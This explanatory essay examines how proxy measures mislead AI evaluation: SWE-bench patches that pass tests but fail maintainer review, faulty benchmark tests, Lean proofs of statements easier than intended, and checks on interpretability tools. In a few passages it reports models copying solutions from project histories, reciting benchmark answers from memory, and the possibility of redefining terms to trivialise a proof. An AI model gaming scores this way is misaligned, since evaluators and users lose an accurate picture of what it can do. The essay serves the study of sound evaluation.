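The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection from an older set. It has 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each began as an *issue*, a report of a fault or missing feature, that somebody later resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's login code queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username, and the human fix added two lines that stop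 the code early in that case.

An AI agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. Tests in the second group pass on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

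The target problem is to write a patch that the project's *maintainers*, the people who look after it and choose which changes to merge, would accept. The proxy problem is to write a patch that passes the tests. Tests are fast and reusable, and they need no human reviewer. But whoever wrote the human fix usually wrote the tests too, to check one particular change that a maintainer was also going to read.

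### A small review in 2025

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. This was puzzling because leading models could already solve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared grading by tests with review by people. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The staff estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of human work on average,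 about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

Four passing patches from one model are very little evidence, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. They also had no human patches for comparison, so nobody could tell how many of those would have passed the same review.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) dealt with most of these weaknesses. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) METR paid four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the 500 issues. A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

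The maintainers' verdict is the *criterion measure* here, a slower or more expensive measure of the target problem that people trust enough to check the proxy against. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI, since someone who dislikes AI-written code might judge it more harshly. The blinding was imperfect because AI-written code has recognisable patterns, and a maintainer might remember a human patch the project merged years before.

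Expert judgement is also inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad, and METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept a model's patches for 34 per cent of the issues, its adjusted rate is 50 per cent. The automated score needs no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

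Before the adjustment, acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated score. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These two figures are enough to recover the averages behind them. If a is the automated score and m the unadjusted acceptance rate, then

a − m = 34.9
a − m / 0.68 = 24.2

which gives m ≈ 23 and a ≈ 58. The agents passed the tests on about 58 per cent of the issues. Maintainers accepted patches for 23 per cent, or about 33 per cent after the adjustment. METR summarises this by saying that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the passing patches. On these averages the share is nearer to four in ten.

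Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad ones, the true share of good patches is lower than the adjusted rate. The 68 per cent is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 80 per cent, and a gap of about 16 to 29 points would remain across that range.

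### Why maintainers turned patches down

Some of the maintainers' objections concerned code quality, such as verbosity or disregard for the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. But maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or did not fix the issue, and the tests are supposed to catch those failures. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

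Fussy reviewers cannot fully explain the gap, because additional tests expose some of the same errors. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the human fix modified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests on patches from three tools and found that on average 7.8 per cent of the passing patches were wrong. This lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points. That is much less than METR's 24 points, so most of the gap probably comes from problems that the projects' own tests don't cover, though the two studies looked at different agents.

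METR made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in every passing patch of the 2025 study. But the maintainers had to work without the automatic checks they normally use, and many of the issues were years old.

The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

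### Is the gap growing?

METR estimates that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score. If that were right, the benchmark would be exaggerating progress as well as the current level of ability. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and the estimate depends heavily on which data go into it:

| Data | How much more slowly acceptance rose (points a year) | Standard error |
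|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that were state of the art at release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score. METR itself calls the evidence on the trend weak.

The LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further, concluding from the same acceptance rates that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It predicted each model's rate from those of the others and found that a flat line predicted better than a rising one, with a squared error of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129. Five data points are too few to support this conclusion. Noise can easily distort a slope fitted to so few points, so a flat line will often predict better even when there is a real upward trend. Commenters also objected that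 the sample mixed top models with cheaper ones and stopped just before a jump in quality that many users had noticed.

### Newer models and other reviews

METR does not claim to have found a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. METR's Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, has pointed out that even a tenfold gap closes quickly if capabilities double every three to six months.

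Nobody appears to have repeated the blinded review with 2026 models and published the results. The nearest work comes from companies that have built their own benchmarks. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, worked with maintainers of 36 projects, who wrote down for each task what would make them accept or refuse a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50.

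One of these tasks shows what a test of the output can miss. The agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others the old way. The output is the same as if the function had printed every line. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a reason to refuse the patch.

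Snorkel, a company that supplies data for AI, separates passing tests from code quality in its own benchmark. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the tests of behaviour on 62.1 per cent of tasks, but only 34.7 per cent when code quality also counted. Both companies chose their own tasks and rely partly on language models as judges. Their figures suggest that the gap persists in models newer than those in METR's study, but are weak evidence of its size on ordinary work.

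Maintainers can be wrong too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 met the study's standard for a real improvement, and nine gave no significant gain or made things worse. A merge is good evidence that a project wants a change, but someone has to time the program to find out whether the change makes it faster. A maintainer who merges the change without timing it is also relying on a proxy.

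### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also fail a patch that solves the problem. OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of problems |
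|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for something the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

An example of the first fault comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue asks for diagrams to show certain type information. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct patch that calls its function something else fails at once. An example of the second comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The human patch fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark gives the agent only one.

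The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, so an agent that solved every other problem but could not guess the hidden requirements would score about 84 per cent. But Vals AI's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent in September 2026. At that score, the model failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

Some of the faults may have been less serious than the engineers thought. Models may also have seen the answers in training, since the projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. Every leading model that OpenAI checked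 could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. The last few points on this benchmark may therefore reflect memorization more than skill.

### Why one audit found 59 per cent and another 5 to 10

An earlier report from the research institute Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), gave a much lower estimate of the share of flawed problems, 5 to 10 per cent. The two percentages seem to conflict mainly because they cover different sets of problems.

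| | Brand and Denain | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems considered | 85 that none of the top five systems solved | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently |
| Problems inspected | 40 | 138 |
| Flawed | 14 (35%) | 82 (59.4%) |
| Implied share of all 500 | about 6 to 10% | at least 16.4% |

Brand and Denain applied their 35 per cent to the other unsolved problems, which gave about 6 per cent of the benchmark. They reached 10 per cent by assuming the same rate among problems that only one or two of the five systems had solved. OpenAI's 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems it audited. Both teams examined problems that looked hard, and unfair tests are most likely there because a test that rejects correct patches makes a problem look hard. Neither 35 nor 59.4 per cent is therefore the rate for a typical problem.

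The estimates still disagree, with one at 5 to 10 per cent and the other at 16 per cent or more. This may be because OpenAI inspected more than three times as many problems and had more people review each one. Leniency by Brand and Denain probably does not explain the gap, since they say they were deliberately strict. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, still cites the lower estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

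These faults could undermine METR's result, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. METR checked this by having maintainers read 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because a patch can be wrong even when the tests are unfair. The 31 patches were not a random sample, but correcting for the error found in them hardly changed METR's results.

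### The replacement had the same trouble

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's estimate of about 30 per cent lies between the two. Unlike the 59.4 per cent, it is a share of the whole public set, though the reviewers did not look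 at tasks the filter had not flagged.

Some tests were too strict. The engineers also found that the tests for 9.4 per cent of the tasks checked too little, so an incomplete patch could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

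*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had appeared on LessWrong as a warning the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. It reported an audit of 100 tasks, done with help from Claude, in which lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, people should be able to register with an invitation alone, without giving an email address, but both tests supply one, so they don't check this. In another, the tests require a wrong answer. The program has to answer "false" when asked whether 3 is absent from a list that does not contain it.

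The LessWrong author chose the tasks at random, which helps to find tests that are too lenient. An audit that starts from the problems models fail will find tests that are too strict, but it will miss those that are so lenient that wrong solutions pass.

### What a score still supports

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The tests reject every correct patch on 15 of them, accept any patch on 10, and are fair on the other 75. An agent that can solve 60 per cent of the fair tasks scores 10 + 45 = 55, and one that can solve 80 per cent scores 10 + 60 = 70. Both scores are wrong, but the better agent still comes first. But if the weaker agent has memorised the accepted answers to the 15 tasks that reject correct patches, it also scores 70.

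Much the same happens in real rankings. *UTBoost* (2025) added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified and corrected the program that reads the results. This exposed 169 patches that had wrongly passed and changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard. The top two scores, 55 and 54.2 per cent, both fell to 53.6, though a gap of less than a point had never been good evidence that one system was better.

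A change of criterion can matter more than a better set of tests. METR converted its results into *time horizons*, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
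| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

The best model is the same in both columns, but the three in the middle are in the opposite order. These estimates are rough, because most of the benchmark's tasks are short and METR had to extrapolate. Snorkel's results show a similar effect in newer models. Claude Opus 5 leads on tests alone, but ties with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when quality is also scored.

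A model's ranking also depends on the software around it. Brand and Denain note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3 to 70.2 per cent when its developers changed that software. Scores are comparable only if the software is the same or is part of what someone wants to compare.

Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium bugs in Python projects on their own. Later evidence of memorisation weakens this argument, especially for private code that no model has seen. Even without memorisation, the claim would be narrow, because nearly half the problems come from Django and annotators judged that about 90 per cent would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

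On METR's averages, an agent that scores 58 per cent would therefore produce an acceptable patch at the first attempt for only about 33 per cent of a project's issues. A maintainer would still have to read all the passing patches to find out which ones were acceptable.

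## Machine-checked proofs of an easier statement than the one intended

Software tests try a program on a few inputs, so a wrong patch can pass. A mathematical proof covers every case, and a computer can check each step, so a checked proof is one of the most reliable passing results in any field. But the computer checks the proof against a statement that somebody typed in, which may be easier to prove than the one intended.

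### What Lean checks

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This check is useful with language models, which often write convincing arguments that contain a mistake.

Acceptance establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. It does not establish that the statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new or important, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, emphasise. Getting from an accepted proof to a solved problem takes three steps:

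accepted proof → formal statement proved → written problem solved → intended problem solved

Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the written problem, and checking that the written problem matches the intended one requires knowing what its author had in mind.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large open collection of problems written in Lean, gives an example of the second arrow failing. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 1, and required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But in Lean this polynomial also has coefficients of 0 for x³, x⁴ and so on, and 0 is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" was true simply because it could have no counterexample. The corrected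 definition looks only at powers up to the polynomial's degree.

### The two versions of problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, collects on a website. The site has become an informal benchmark for AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev proved problem 124 on the site using Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean.

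In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked the Lean community's forum whether Aristotle's proof was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the statement was right. Bloom wrote the same day that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The proof did not appear to apply to the harder version.

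Both versions start with a list of different whole numbers, the bases d₁, …, dᵣ. Each is at least 3, and together they satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

- *Easier version*: the sum may use any powers, including d⁰ = 1.
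- *Harder version*: the sum may use only the powers dᵏ, dᵏ⁺¹ and so on, for any k ≥ 1 fixed in advance, and the bases have no common factor greater than 1.

The easier version does not ban small powers, so it follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. The criterion applies to the available powers listed in increasing order. If the first is 1 and each later one is at most 1 more than the total of those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of some of them. This is because if the terms so far can make every number up to their total S, and the next term x is at most S + 1, then adding x to those sums extends the range to S + x without a gap.

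Now take any power x greater than 1 on the list. For a base d, let dᵉ be its first power that is at least x. The smaller powers of d add up to

1 + d + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1)

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least (x − 1) × [1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)], which is at least x − 1. So x is at most 1 more than the total before it. This satisfies Brown's criterion and proves the easier version.

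The same calculation falls short without the small powers. The remaining powers of d below x add up to at least (x − dᵏ)/(d − 1). For the bases 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, this guarantees a total of only x − 4, but the criterion needs x − 1. With k = 2 it guarantees only x − 18. The criterion also fails at the start. For k = 1 the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no sum of distinct terms makes 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The harder problem is to determine whether such gaps always come to an end.

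The harder version also needs the condition on common factors. If every base were a multiple of 3, every sum would be too. The easier version avoids this problem because its sums can include 1s.

### Which version Erdős meant

The formal statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not rely on it, so its success was not the result of a mistranslation. The easier version appears in two 1997 problem collections by Erdős, and the harder one comes from his 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li.

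Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind in 1997 and miswrote it. He also gave a reason to doubt this: the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Either way, a Lean expert who compared the 1997 text with the formal statement would have had no reason to reject the formal statement, and finding the harder version required knowing the problem's history.

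It was fair to say that Aristotle had answered a question Erdős left open. It had also solved a problem open for nearly 30 years, but describing it that way suggested that people had tried and failed, which Bloom doubted. He had not tried the problem himself, and he thought it about as hard as problems in mathematical competitions, where AI systems had already done well. Judging the problem's difficulty by its age meant relying on another proxy.

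### Problem 728

In the case of problem 728, the same kind of doubt led to a stronger result. This problem uses factorials, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. It asks how large a + b − n can be if

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

Without further conditions, the problem has a trivial answer. If a = n, then a + b − n = b, and both sides equal n! b!, so the gap can be as large as anyone likes. Sothanaphan (2026) writes in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that the wording on Bloom's site was too vague to show what Erdős had intended.

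On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a proof that Aristotle had written in Lean from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. People on the site's forum agreed that it settled one version of the problem, perhaps not the intended one, and called it a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had identified as the real problem. On 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version.

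The final theorem takes any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2. It states that infinitely many a, b and n satisfy the divisibility condition together with

εn ≤ a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n and C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n

The first condition rules out the trivial answer a = n. Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI working autonomously.

Lean's check did not distinguish the partial result from the full one, so that was left to forum participants, who did it only after seeing a proof. Choosing the intended version of a problem after seeing a proof is risky, because people may be tempted to settle on whichever version the proof covers. These participants chose a version the proof did not cover, which makes their judgement more credible.

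Even a proof of the intended version may add little to mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Problem 728 as a minor open problem that was solved with known methods. Carl Pomerance, who had published related work in 2015, said that modifying his own argument should give a similar result.

The label "open" can also be wrong. Barreto had claimed a solution to problem 333 ten days before his announcement about 728, and within hours another user found that Erdős had resolved the problem in 1977. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* adds that problem 397, which AI also solved, had appeared on a Chinese olympiad selection test in 2012.

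### How often the formal statement is wrong

The Formal Conjectures collection, which Google DeepMind maintains, has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Its contributors have found and fixed 291 statements that did not say what they were supposed to:

| Where the error arose | Cases |
|---|---|
| In the translation into Lean | 252 |
| In conventions that the text leaves unstated | 23 |
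| In the text itself | 16 |

A missing convention may be as simple as "for all sufficiently large N", which a mathematician assumes when reading the question. *Formal Conjectures* classes only one case, Problem 728, as a mathematical error in the source.

An unfaithful statement is not always easier than the intended one. An audit of 100 statements, all solved problems or supporting facts, found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of these were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended.

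Even if only 3 per cent of statements are weakened, they can account for a large share of the accepted proofs, because a system will solve weakened statements more often than faithful ones. Suppose a collection has 1,000 open conjectures, 30 of which are much easier than intended. A system that proves half of those 30 and 2 per cent of the other 970 will produce about 34 accepted proofs, and 15 of them, or 44 per cent, will be of the wrong statement. The same selection effect inflated the top score among a hundred methods.

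The percentages in this example are made up, but some evidence supports the pattern. Google DeepMind regularly runs its theorem prover AlphaProof on the whole collection, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that when people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, a benchmark of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, also expects faulty statements to be easier to resolve.

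He also reports some contrary evidence. An earlier AI system had resolved 44 of the 492 conjectures, and people who reviewed those 44 found no faulty statements. Such conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations, so there is less to get wrong than with, say, infinite graphs.

The collection's maintainers now run AlphaProof on new statements before accepting them, and if a proof comes too easily, a person rechecks the wording. They also ask contributors to prove small facts that should hold if a definition is right. For the polynomials with odd coefficients, checking that x² + 3x + 1 meets the definition would have exposed the error at once.

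### Counting solved problems

Larger studies have had the same problem. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini models on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The models answered in ordinary language, an AI filter narrowed down the answers, and human experts judged those that remained. Quanta Magazine reports that the team solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

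Many of the other technically correct answers were mathematically empty, because the system had misread the problem or the notation was ambiguous. The team did not rely on Lean to judge these answers, so formal proof did not cause this error. A human referee who checks only whether each step follows can make the same error.

Formal proofs raise a further question about what to count. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report that their best agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes cover seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of those:

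| Problem | What the agent settled |
|---|---|
| 125, 152 and 846 | The whole problem |
| 26 | The whole problem, by disproving a weaker variant |
| 741 | Two of three readings of an ambiguous part (the site now marks it solved) |
| 12 | Two of three parts |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős had also posed |

Disproving a weaker statement also disproves the stronger one, so the weaker statement is sometimes the better target, as in Problem 26. Proving it, however, leaves the stronger statement open.

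The ambiguous word in problem 741 was "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. As one counts higher, this share may approach a limit or keep swinging between two levels. The agent disproved the claim for sets with a limit and proved it for the upper level. The version for the lower level is still open.

All nine proofs are correct, and the agents also helped by catching flawed formal statements, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. But saying the agents solved "nine problems" overstates the result.

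### A harder test with an expert's help

Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark, partly because the problems differ so much in difficulty and in how much effort people have put into them. In 2026, he and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI built a test that deals with this objection. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from 652 open problems. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

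He also settled the wording in advance. Of the 68 formal statements, 50 came from Formal Conjectures, and where the collection offered several versions of a problem, he chose the one that best represented it. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and he reviewed each one. When a problem contained several possible questions, he chose the one closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

A program called Comparator then checks each submission against a trusted copy of the statement and rejects a proof of any other statement, however similar. It also requires every definition behind the statement to be unchanged, since a model that redefined "prime" to include all numbers could make a hard claim about primes trivial. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and repeats the kernel's check from scratch.

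A stricter checker can change a score. In *OEIS Open*, an older checker accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 conjectures, but the stricter Comparator reduced the total to 144. Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements were defective and accepted two proofs on which the older checker had run out of resources.

Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture in *FrontierMath Erdős*, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved problem 1, a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", but this did not count because it cost $405, which was over the limit.

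Two of these models had done far better on a random sample of 100 conjectures from *OEIS Open*, with a smaller budget of $200 each. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 43 per cent. Both benchmarks consist of open conjectures and accept only checked proofs, yet the scores differ greatly, so saying that a system "solves open problems" means little without specifying which problems.

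With only 68 conjectures, two successes are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 per cent. But counting further runs, which had varying budgets and set-ups, Astra resolved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so its two successes were not flukes. It also resolved problems 1, 548 and 571 in these runs, bringing its total to five. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in all, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

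A low score on a hard test can quickly go out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. This count isn't comparable with Astra's 3 per cent, because it includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI and at any cost.

### What expert review can miss

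Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the choice of problems is one mathematician's judgement. Seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of Bloom's, so a single new idea might conceivably solve several at once. The test can also underrate a model, because a correct argument may depend on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library, and the model then fails unless it proves those too.

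Comparator guarantees only that nobody has changed the statement. If the trusted copy is wrong, Comparator will accept a proof of the wrong statement. Bloom's review reduces this risk, but it covered the wording of only the 18 new statements. The other 50 depend mainly on earlier review at Formal Conjectures.

Some faults are hard to see even in a famous problem. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, considered including Vaught's conjecture, which says roughly that certain logical theories have either countably many different models or as many as there are real numbers. The available version was only a claim about these sizes. The continuum hypothesis says that no size lies between the two, so that version follows immediately if the hypothesis is assumed, and the reviewers left the conjecture out.

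### Famous problems with the statement fixed in advance

AI systems had solved well-known problems before *FrontierMath Erdős* appeared. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946 and many mathematicians had worked on. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, and one of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Bloom calls the disproof and the solutions to two other famous Erdős problems a watershed. The trouble with problem 124 therefore does not show a limit on what AI can do in mathematics.

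Some later results had the further safeguard of a formal statement written before the solution, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known question about polynomials, and said Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. Formal Conjectures already contained a statement of the conjecture, and a formal proof confirmed that the counterexample disproves that statement.

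OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for settling whether solutions to these equations can break down, and its official statement lists four alternatives. OpenAI's Lean proof uses the statement from Formal Conjectures with only technical adaptations and establishes two of the four, both of which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. These two alternatives do not settle whether solutions can break down without an outside force.

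## Interpretability tools scored on reconstruction and readable labels

*Interpretability* researchers examine the inside of a neural network to learn what it computes, well enough to predict or change its behaviour. They have no answer key to check their findings against, because nobody knows in advance which concepts a network uses. They have therefore often judged their tools on two easier problems: producing explanations that look sensible, and reconstructing the network's internal activity with little error.

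### Heat maps that did not depend on the network

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. If the classifier answers "bird", a map that highlights the bird can look right without explaining the answer. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the classifier, also highlights the bird.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced the network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should look very different after the change. For example, if a tiny network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the simplest kind of map shows how strongly the output responds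 to each input. Those values are w₁ and w₂, so replacing the weights changes the map.

The second test used a new network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. This network memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects the relation between images and labels should change in this test too.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. The bird's outline stayed visible, but the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original's. The outline survived partly because a pixel with the value zero in the input is also zero in the map, whatever the weights are.

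Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that the map is correct. A failure may also reflect the test images as much as the method. When an image contains only one object, a good map and a bad one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the first test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed originally, passed on these images.

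### How a sparse autoencoder works

For every *token* (a word or part of a word) that a language model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A single one of these numbers often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this is because the network represents more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept is a direction f in the space of activations, and only a few are present at a time:

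x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ, with most of the a's equal to zero

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to recover these directions. It works in three steps:

1. The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of features, z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For one layer of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, a typical autoencoder turns 2,304 activations into 73,728 features.
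2. The decoder multiplies each feature by its own direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂ = W₂z + b₂.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, λ times the sum of the features' values, which pushes most of them to zero. Instead of using this penalty, some designs, such as TopK, keep a fixed number of the largest features and set the rest to zero.

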